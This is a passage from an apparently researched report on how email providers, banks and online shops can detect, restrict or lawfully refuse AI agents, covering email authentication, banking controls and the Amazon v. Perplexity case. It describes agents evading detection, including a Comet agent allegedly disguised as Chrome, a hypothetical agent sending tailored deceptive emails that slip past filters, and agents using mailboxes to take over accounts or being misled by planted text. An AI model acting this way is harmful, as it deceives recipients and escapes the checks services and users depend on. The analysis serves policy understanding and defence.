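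A fraudster can pass both SPF and DKIM with their own domain while showing the recipient somebody else's address in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) prevents this by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the "From" line. The owner of the "From" domain can ask email providers to reject messages that fail DMARC, but each provider decides whether to comply.

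*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) dates the current version of DMARC, *RFC 9989*, to 20 May. In it, Herr and Levine write that a DMARC pass carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner. Like a Web Bot Auth signature, a pass proves only which domain is responsible. DMARC doesn't check the name before the @ sign, so the neighbour's provider has to rely on Google to stop one Gmail user from posing as another.

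Once a provider knows the domain, it can judge a message by the domain's reputation, which depends on earlier mail from that domain. A domain's reputation suffers when recipients report its mail as spam or when it sends a lot of mail to addresses that don't exist. Gmail's reputation protects the agent. The neighbour's provider could block one Gmail address but could hardly refuse all mail from Gmail.

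None of these checks determines whether a person or a program sent the message. Shops and banks have sent receipts and statements automatically for decades, so a provider that refused all automated mail would block a lot of mail that its users want.

### Rules for bulk senders

Large providers have stricter rules for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to use SPF or DKIM, and bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that reaches this number once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

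Google also tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, those limits are roughly five and fifteen reports a day. A bulk sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that rate for seven days in a row. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules.

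Since May 2025, Microsoft has applied similar rules to domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts. These domains must use all three standards. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that fails goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may reject it if the problem continues. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the error message rejected senders receive.

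Yahoo does not publish how many emails make someone a bulk sender, according to *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, a summary by the email company Palisade, which last checked the rules in July 2026. Yahoo requires bulk senders to use all three standards and limits spam reports to 0.3%.

An agent's operator can avoid the stricter rules by sending fewer emails, and could probably meet them anyway. Anyone who registers a domain, including a fraudster, can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it. But a new domain or mailbox has yet to earn a good reputation, and providers watch it closely. Amplemarket's *Gmail account suspended*, a help page for sales teams, warns that a new mailbox can run into trouble if it goes from sending no emails to sending 25 in a day.

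The hardest agent to stop by these methods would use an account several years old and send a few dozen emails a day. If it tailored each email to deceive its recipient, perhaps few recipients would recognise the fraud and report it. Providers also filter messages by content, but a filter that looks for many copies of the same text would catch few of these emails.

### How providers treat agents

Google has written a rule specifically for agents. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) describes terms that Google published on 24 November. From 1 February 2027, a program that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" must reach Gmail through a Model Context Protocol server that Google runs for agents. The terms forbid disguising an agent to avoid the rule. Google can restrict the program's access or suspend the account of anyone who breaks the rule.

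This arrangement lets Google refuse some of an agent's actions and allow others. At its launch, the Gmail server let any agent search a mailbox, read messages and write drafts, but only Google's partners could send messages through it. Anthropic already advertised that its connector for Claude could send and reply. An independent developer's agent could only leave a draft for its user to send, even if the user had given it permission to do more.

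The rule depends heavily on developers' honesty, because they declare an agent by ticking a box when they register the program. The definition of an agent is broad enough that it may cover a personal script that passes someone's inbox to a model. As with Slack's API limits, an agent may also be able to avoid the rule by opening Gmail in its user's browser. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported that business customers and developers objected to the new controls because they could make agents harder to build.

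There is little public evidence of providers closing mailboxes because an agent was running them. The best-known disputes concern Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. In February 2026, Google cut off users who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, and said their Gmail still worked. But PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts. One of them posted a notice from Google that cited a policy violation but did not mention OpenClaw.

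In November, a complaint spread widely online from a developer who said Google had suspended his entire account while he was trying to use Antigravity. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Google said its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had made a mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI. Google then changed Antigravity's terms so that users who break them lose access to the tool but not their whole account, according to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026).

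Systems that detect hijacked accounts could flag agents by accident. Amplemarket lists logins from unfamiliar locations as one cause of Gmail suspensions, and an agent that runs in the cloud may log in from a data centre far from its user.

AgentMail's *What to do if Gmail bans your AI agent* claims that Gmail disables agents' accounts more often than Google admits. AgentMail sells mailboxes for agents, so it benefits if people believe this. The other reports are anecdotes. In *My gmail account was blocked*, a forum user who was building an AI app with Gmail's programming interface lost access to their account until they contacted support, but they only suspected the app was the cause. In *Google Cloud suspension for “abusive activity” while using n8n (Gmail API only)*, another user reported that Google suspended a project they used to automate email. Neither report shows that Google objected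 to AI agents specifically.

### Spam, blocklists and McColo

The long history of spam blocking shows that independent networks can refuse the same sender without coordinating. Each network decides what mail to accept, but many consult the same blocklists. If the publisher of a widely used list adds an address, even by mistake, servers around the world can start refusing its mail without any agreement between their owners.

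Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks sources of spam, publishes several such lists. Its Policy Blocklist contains IP addresses that should not deliver mail directly to other networks, including those of many home internet connections. A person who runs an open-weight agent at home can't easily run a mail server there, because many networks would refuse its messages whatever they contained. The agent needs an account with an email provider, and the provider can close that account.

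Networks have also tried to stop spam at its source. In 2008, much of the world's spam came from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Several botnets took their instructions from servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. The Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both withdrew their service, and McColo went offline on 11 November. According to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009), six major botnets lost contact with the computers they controlled, which then stopped sending spam.

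Estimates of the drop in spam vary because each company measured a different sample of mail. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* reported that the security company IronPort measured a 41% drop by the next day, from an October average of 190 billion messages a day to a rate of 112 billion. Google's review of the year's spam, *2008* (2009), put the drop at 70%.

McColo briefly got back online on the weekend of 15 November before losing its connection again. By 25 November, spam had doubled in a week (Prince, *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*, 2008). Google reported in late January that spam had risen 156% since November. If that rise started from the low point after the 70% drop, spam was back to about 77% of its earlier level. It fully recovered in the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), so the recovery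 took about four months.

Clayton's study suggests that people's inboxes improved less than these figures imply. He examined mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the disconnection, the provider rejected 900,000 emails because their addresses did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Emails stopped by a blocklist also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Simple checks had therefore already been catching much of the spam that disappeared.

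Later disconnections had even less effect. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered in under a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after another host, Real Host, went offline. Security teams then attacked the botnets and badly damaged several. Yet spam in early 2010 was 6% higher than a year before, because spammers could buy or rent another botnet when they lost one. Google had already suspected after the McColo disconnection that spammers were building sturdier botnets to survive the next one.

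Filtering by recipients' email providers remained effective for longer than any of these disconnections. Google estimated that a user without protection would have received 45,000 spam messages in 2008. Email remained usable because providers kept refusing most spam as it arrived, even after the spammers recovered. Disconnecting McColo had such a large effect at first because so many infected computers depended on that one company's servers. Agents that run separately on their users' own machines would not have that weakness.

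### The mailbox as a way into other accounts

An agent whose email provider closes its mailbox can lose more than the ability to send messages. Many services confirm a new account by emailing a link to its owner, and most let people reset a forgotten password the same way. An agent that controls a mailbox can therefore open accounts under that address and may be able to take over existing accounts registered to it. Without the mailbox, the agent can do neither, but it stays logged in wherever it already has a working session or access token.

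Milder refusals don't stop an agent from collecting confirmation links. A business user who exceeds Google's sending limit can still receive mail, so an agent using the account could keep collecting the links. Google's launch rules for its Gmail server let an agent read a mailbox but not send from it, which also allows the agent to collect them. To prevent this without closing the account, the provider has to stop the agent from reading the mail.

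An agent can also get another mailbox. AgentMail lets programs create their own inboxes, and an agent could use one to sign up for new services. It would have more trouble with its old accounts, because those services would keep sending password resets to the closed address. Websites can refuse sign-ups from unfamiliar email domains, as many already do with throwaway addresses, but this also turns away people who use small providers.

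Closing the account also harms the user. Sharma points out that someone who loses a Google account loses their photos, their files and every service they sign into with Google. The provider can avoid this by cancelling the agent's access token. If the agent has the user's password instead of a token, the provider can lock the account until the user proves their identity and chooses a new password.

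## What can banks refuse?

A bank can refuse an agent at more points than an email provider can, and it knows each customer's legal name. But banks designed most of their checks to catch criminals who pose as customers. An agent acting with a real customer's permission can pass many of them, because the customer, the account and often the device are genuine.

### From opening an account to closing it

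A bank's first chance to refuse an AI agent comes when a customer opens an account and the bank checks their identity. An agent cannot open an ordinary bank account in its own name, so it has to use one that belongs to a person or a company. The identity check gives the bank somebody to contact and perhaps to hold responsible, whereas a personhood credential can hide its holder's name. But the check may have happened years before the agent makes a payment, and it doesn't show who is operating the account at that point.

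At login, the bank sees a password, a device and a network address. When all three are the customer's own, software looks to the bank like the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told a conference that he had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish them from him.

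Many banks already block agents from internet banking because much of the automated traffic there is malicious, according to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*. Banks find it harder to tell which agents to let through. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* cites figures from the security company Darwinium that 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries.

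The agent may instead reach the account through an outside company. In open banking, customers let other companies use their account data through a programming interface, as the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* describes. In some countries, those companies can also start payments. The bank sees the company's name and the customer's permission, which it can cancel. It may not be able to tell that an AI agent chose the payment, because the company might use the same connection for an ordinary budgeting app.

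Before the money leaves, the bank can ask the customer to confirm the payment. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication when a user starts an electronic payment. This generally means checking at least two independent elements drawn from knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint) (Freshfields, 2026). If the customer approves the £600 with a fingerprint on their phone, the bank has good evidence that a person agreed to it. The customer may still approve a mistake, for instance if the agent took the account number from a forged invoice.

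The bank also examines the payment itself. Transmit Security's *Blinded by the AI Agent* (2025) describes software that checks for too many transactions in a short time or for unusual amounts. This software works without identifying who gave the instruction, so it is probably the bank's best defence against an undeclared agent with a valid login. It would usually allow one payment to a builder but would probably stop a hundred payments to new payees within an hour. The same rule could also stop a harmless agent that pays a small firm's bills in one batch.

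A bank that suspects wrongdoing can hold the payment or freeze the account. According to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), UK firms may delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying. Suspecting that an agent sent the payment would not be enough by itself. Freezing the account stops every agent that uses it, however the agent gets access, but it may also block the customer's own payments, such as rent.

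A bank that had to stop a malfunctioning agent today would do better to freeze the account than to close it, because closing takes longer. UK firms must give customers 90 days' notice and a clear explanation, with some exceptions. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has pledged to crack down on discriminatory "debanking", according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*. That campaign isn't about AI agents, but it gives banks another reason to be careful about closing accounts.

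### Passwords and authorised interfaces

A bank can control an agent much more precisely when the agent connects through an authorised interface than when it has the customer's password. Akoya (2026), which provides such an interface, says the bank can see who is accessing data, what they are taking and when the customer's consent expires. Either the bank or the customer can revoke that consent. An agent with the password might log in as the customer thousands of times a month, and if it can read the customer's email or texts, it may also pass the second security check.

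A password also lets the agent do nearly everything the customer can do online. With an interface, the customer could let a budgeting agent read transactions but not pay anyone. The bank can cancel just that permission, as an email provider can for a mailbox. But to remove an agent that has the password, the bank must make the customer choose a new one, and the customer can then give the new password to the same agent.

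Callsign is less confident about interfaces. It argues that when banks block agents from internet banking, the agents customers have authorised move to the interface, where banks have limited visibility. Akoya and Callsign each sell a remedy for the problem they describe, but both arguments have some merit. A bank can identify the company that connects through an interface, but it can't see the typing and pointer movements from which it might infer what is operating the account.

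Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, spoke about "know-your-agent" checks at the same conference as Ward. According to American Banker, she wants banks to confirm that they are dealing with the right human and the right agent, that the agent has permission to act, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. A well-designed interface can help establish the agent's identity and permission, but not what the customer meant.

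### The precedent of screen scraping

Banks have been in dispute for about ten years with companies that log in as bank customers. Apps such as Venmo and Chime need data from people's bank accounts, and they get it through data aggregators such as Plaid and Trustly, which collect it from many banks. American Banker's *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data* explains how aggregators used to do this by screen scraping. They showed the customer a page that looked like the bank's own, with its logo, and the customer entered a user name and password. The aggregator then logged in to the bank's website as the customer and copied the data.

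Banks could more easily refuse password-based access once there was another way to get the data. As interfaces spread, agreements between banks and aggregators meant that customers often no longer had to share their passwords, according to EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown*. Fidelity and then Charles Schwab restricted password-based access, and Wells Fargo and PNC told Trustly to stop scraping.

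JPMorgan Chase caused an outcry when it introduced fees for access to customers' data. It has since struck agreements involving fees with several aggregators, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*. A fee can be a partial refusal. If a bank charged for each request, an agent that checked a balance every few minutes could become too expensive to run, while one that checked once a day would hardly be affected.

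This precedent suggests that a bank should offer agents an authorised route before it closes the unauthorised one. It is less reassuring about agents that nobody offers as a service. A bank can negotiate with Trustly, a company with a reputation to protect, but when a customer runs an open-weight agent on their own computer, the bank can contact only the customer. Some agents also still use the customer's login to read the screen, and JPMorgan was still trying to block them in October 2026.

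### Access rules in late 2026

American banks can set such terms partly because the federal rule on access is not in force. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the CFPB issued a rule to implement it in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule would require deposit-taking institutions with at least $850 million in assets, and certain other companies, to give customers and authorised third parties electronic access to account information, including 24 months of transactions. It would also prohibit fees for this access.

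Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) reports that the largest institutions were due to comply by 1 April 2026, but a federal court had barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsidered it. In August 2025 the CFPB had asked for comments on fees, security and who can serve as a consumer's "representative" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The last question matters most for agents, because if an AI company or its agent does not count as a representative, a bank could refuse it data without breaking the rule.

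A year later the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026)). The CFPB had not yet released the text when PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reported that it was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. In Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026), experts predict that either banks or financial technology firms will sue, depending on the fees. American banks may therefore keep setting their own terms for some time.

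The EU gives banks less freedom to refuse licensed companies and plans to give them more support against screen scraping. The planned successor to its current payment rules consists of a Payment Services Regulation and a directive known as PSD3. Under the new rules, according to Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era*, each bank must run a dedicated interface, and outside providers must identify themselves and may not scrape the customer's pages. The bank may not obstruct these providers, for example by demanding strong authentication more often than necessary. Customers get a dashboard for managing the permissions they have given.

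These duties apply to companies that provide a payment or data service. It is less clear whether they cover a program a customer runs at home to operate their own bank's website, so the ban on scraping may not determine whether banks can refuse open-weight agents.

The EU rules are close to adoption but not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its positions on 29 October by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Most of the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). If they enter into force in early 2027, most will apply from late 2028, and the existing requirements for strong authentication will continue until then.

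In the UK, HM Treasury plans to move the detailed authentication rules from legislation to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, which could then adapt them more easily. The Treasury also wants to give licensed companies the right to lodge a mandate with a bank for a series of payments. A customer could approve such a mandate once and let an agent make many payments under it. The bank could no longer ask about each payment, but it could refuse any outside the mandate.

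The FCA said in March that it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation. Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026) called this the FCA's most concrete commitment on the subject so far. The Treasury's consultation asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change. It closed on 6 October, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*, and The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists the government's response as due in the fourth quarter.

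### Who bears the loss when an agent errs

Payment law generally distinguishes payments the customer authorised from unauthorised ones. A thief who takes over an account makes an unauthorised payment, whether or not the thief uses AI. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes cases that fit this distinction badly. An agent might pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or choose a fraudulent seller because of misleading text planted online. The customer let the agent pay, and the payment may have passed every authentication check, but the customer never wanted that result.

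Assigning the loss first requires working out whether the agent exceeded its authority, according to a speaker quoted by Pinsent Masons. In a speech, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, compared the problem to the ordinary law of agency, under which a person is typically responsible for an agent who stays within their remit. That comparison helps only if somebody has defined the remit, and an instruction to "keep my bills low" leaves much of it undefined. In a separate analysis, Pinsent Masons finds it unclear whether the customer who deployed the agent, its developer or somebody else is liable for its errors.

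Some companies set by contract who bears the risk of an agent's transactions, and they have chosen opposite answers. The brokerage Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account with spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off, but under its terms customers assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". American Express launched a programme in April 2026 that includes protection for purchases made by agents, which The Payments Association describes as the first of its kind from a card scheme.

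Under the new rules in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026), a technical company that fails to support strong authentication can be liable for the direct financial damage, up to the amount of the payment. This could matter when an agent's software breaks the authentication process, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent authenticated properly and bought the wrong thing.

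A bank has a strong reason to block AI agents if it must refund customers for the agents' mistakes, but may let them in too easily if it can pass the losses on to customers. Ashfords warns that holding providers responsible for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. It recommends keeping a record of what the agent did and why, and turning consent into limits that software can enforce, such as a maximum amount, a list of approved payees and an expiry date.

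Companies' treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money. Ward likewise thinks consumers' agents will need this kind of permission, with limits set by the bank. With a £700 limit and the builder on the approved list, the bank could pay the £600 invoice and automatically decline a second payment that would take the total over the limit, without having to judge whether the agent had made a mistake. Ward expects regulators to write new rules only after "a new set of accidents".

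### Why a bank is harder to replace than a website

An agent turned away by one shop can try another within seconds. But if a bank freezes an account, the agent can't use the money in it, and the agent's owner has to open another account under their own name and pass another identity check. The owner can't set up their own bank at home, as they could a website or mail server. Many people's wages and regular bills also go through one account. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* observes that earlier waves of financial technology left banks with the current account, the direct deposit of wages and the regulatory standing that comes with deposit insurance.

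Still, no single bank controls access to payments. HM Treasury counts nearly 1,200 authorised or registered payment firms in the UK, besides its banks and building societies. A customer refused by one provider can apply to others, which may not know about the refusal. Athinathan said banks are held back partly by rules that limit how freely they can share signs of fraud.

Identity checks also lose much of their value when people lend or sell their accounts. The bank has checked the person who opened the account, but somebody else's agent may now be using it. Payment monitoring may reveal a sudden change in how the account is used, and freezing the account would still stop the agent from using it. But the customer may know very little about the agent, and the agent's operator could move to another account.

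An agent can also pay through a business. If a company takes orders from many agents and pays suppliers from its own account, its bank sees the company's payments but not the agents behind them. The bank can ask the company to drop a dangerous agent, or it can close the company's account, which cuts off all the company's customers. It would hesitate to close a large client's account. If the business is a licensed payment institution, the new EU rules will let a bank deny it an account only for serious reasons, such as suspected illegal activity, according to Binar.

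Banks have the least control over money held outside them. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, and their holders can send them to one another without a bank. A bank can refuse a transfer when a customer buys stablecoins from an ordinary account or converts them back into deposits. Between those two points, an agent that holds stablecoins can pay anyone willing to accept them, and only the issuer or a company that stores them for the agent might be able to freeze them. The UK does not yet regulate stablecoins for payments, although the Treasury intends to cover certain kinds.

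## May a service lawfully refuse an agent that its customer has sent?

In the United States, an online shop may generally block a customer's AI agent and forbid such agents in its terms of service. Getting a court to stop the company that supplies the agent is harder. In 2026, for example, Amazon lost a ruling in its case against the AI company Perplexity. In Europe, competition law can also limit when a dominant service may refuse an agent, and authorities there have used it against WhatsApp.

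### Blocking, forbidding and suing

Private companies can mostly choose whom they serve, so a shop can reject an agent's requests without a court's permission. The exceptions come from particular laws, such as the EU rules that stop banks from obstructing licensed payment companies.

A contractual ban binds only those who have agreed to it. Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use, so Amazon can close the account of a customer who sends a forbidden agent, or in principle sue that customer. The company that made the agent may never have agreed to those conditions.

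To get damages or an injunction (a court order to stop) against that company, the shop needs some other legal claim. American websites have often turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s. It is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. For the kind of claim Amazon brought, a victim has to prove that the defendant:

1. intentionally accessed a computer;
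2. had no authorisation, or went beyond it;
3. obtained information by doing so;
4. took the information from a "protected computer", which in practice includes an online shop's servers;
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent that looked very useful to Amazon, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The court held that Facebook could withdraw the company's access even though users had shared their logins, and that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

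### Amazon's complaint and the March injunction

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

In its complaint, Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024. Retail Insight Network reports that a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" was then placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon detected Comet there in August 2025 and objected again. It alleges that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection.

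Amazon also alleged that Comet declared the same browser name as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. An accurate name would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the name after Amazon's first successful block.

Amazon sued in San Francisco on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to keep the Assistant out of the store while the case continued.

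Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, though she had earlier indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 in response, partly on employees' time building tools to detect and block Comet. The injunction never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it pending Perplexity's appeal.

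### The arguments on appeal

Konnath (2026) reports in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* that Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law. Amazon wanted the court to treat the actions of Comet's Assistant as Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct it. The Assistant also decides what to do on a page, whereas an ordinary browser displays it. On this view, the case closely resembled *Power Ventures*, since Perplexity had the customers' consent and continued after Amazon told it to stop.

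Amazon's case is most persuasive on disclosure. If a company may disguise its agent as Chrome, the shop's freedom to refuse that agent is of little practical use, because the shop can't tell when the agent is visiting. An Amazon spokesperson later compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Perplexity replied that its computers had never entered Amazon's. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's own expert conceded this, saying there were "no direct requests from Perplexity". Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details at the checkout, and argued that software has no intentions apart from its user's. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026)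 reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was more concerned about other toolmakers. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) argued on behalf of EFF, Mozilla and others that if supplying a browsing tool could count as hacking, websites could forbid password managers and screen readers. They cited a small browser company that Facebook threatened under anti-hacking laws in 2020 because its product changed how people experienced Facebook.

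They also pointed to people who would lose from a broad reading of the law. Researchers used automated browsers to show that Airbnb hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Shoppers pay more without price-comparison tools. One estimate that McSherry and colleagues cite puts the cost of weakened airfare comparison at $7.3 billion a year.

McSherry and colleagues also argued that most of Amazon's pages are open to anyone. The Ninth Circuit had already held, in a case about LinkedIn profiles, that "without authorization" does not apply to public web pages. This argument would protect an agent that compares the prices of running shoes but not one that logs in and buys a pair, while the argument about toolmakers covers both.

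### Why the court held that the user accesses Amazon

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the outcome depended on which analogy was right. In one, "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

The court rejected that view on 4 August and vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026) began his opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* with the wording of the CFAA, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies. He wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court had to decide who was using it to gain access.

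In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. With Comet, the user's browser requests the page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to the user's computer. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions only with that computer. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. *Power Ventures* did not decide the question, because the court had assumed access there without discussing it.

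Smith also relied on the rule that courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and they interpret the CFAA the same way in civil cases. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to make those customers criminals.

The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's.

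The court's distinction is technically clear, but it depends heavily on the route the messages take. Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the store whether their instructions go through the customer's laptop or straight to Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* advises that an AI company could still be liable if its servers contact the website directly or if it has more control over the agent. The law could therefore treat two agents differently because of where they run, even if they buy the same shoes in the same way.

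Miller (2026) observes in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* that the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Those agents are the hardest for a service to recognise, so although the ruling doesn't restrict technical refusal, it may make it harder.

### What the ruling left open

Smith stressed that the decision applied only to "access" under the two anti-hacking laws and to the facts before the court. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon's losses were large enough. They were ruling on a temporary order, before any trial.

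In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". The court did not order Amazon to admit Comet, and Amazon remained free to block the Assistant whenever it could recognise it.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the new complaint Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August reasoning depended heavily on how the judges believed Comet worked, so it may no longer protect Perplexity if Amazon can prove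 that Comet worked differently.

Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before it filed that complaint. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use people's passwords without seeing them.

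Amazon did not need a court order to block Meta's agent, Muse. It combined a technical block with a contractual ban addressed to its own customers. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon relied on its contractual conditions because Muse had no agent name to list in robots.txt and the CFAA was no longer available. But the CFAA may still be available, because Muse runs on Meta's computers. If those computers contact Amazon directly, the argument that protected Perplexity may not protect Meta.

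### How far a contract reaches

Contract terms are a poor way to stop an agent company. If a customer buys a pair of shoes through a forbidden agent, Amazon loses so little that suing the customer would hardly be worth the lawyers' fees, and it would look terrible. Closing the account is cheaper. To win a contract-based claim against the agent company, Amazon would probably have to show that the company had itself accepted the terms or had wrongly induced customers to break them.

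Such claims can succeed. In comments that follow McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by relaying their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Goldman suggests that Amazon might likewise beat Perplexity under a different law.

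Goldman is torn about whether the law should support these bans. If websites could enforce any restriction in their terms, people would risk legal trouble by visiting a site without first studying its rules. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and server operators need some legal power to fend off attacks. Goldman expects them to claim more power than they need.

A ban that a service states plainly and enforces by closing accounts seems reasonable, since the customer can see the rule and the penalty is limited. Criminal liability for the same conduct would be far out of proportion. But without the CFAA, a company that disguises its agent faces less legal risk, so services have to rely more on detecting such agents.

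### Agents without a user or without a company

The Ninth Circuit could attribute the shopping to a customer because a customer had asked for it. Some agents carry out tasks that no user requested. If a company runs such an agent on its own servers and the agent visits a shop, the company's computers access the shop's, and a court could not easily attribute the visit to anyone else. The company would be a more natural defendant than Perplexity was.

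The question is harder when a person gives an agent a vague goal, such as earning money online, and leaves it running for weeks. Under the court's reasoning, the agent is still a tool, so its owner is probably the one who accesses whatever it enters. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and the owner may never have heard of the website.

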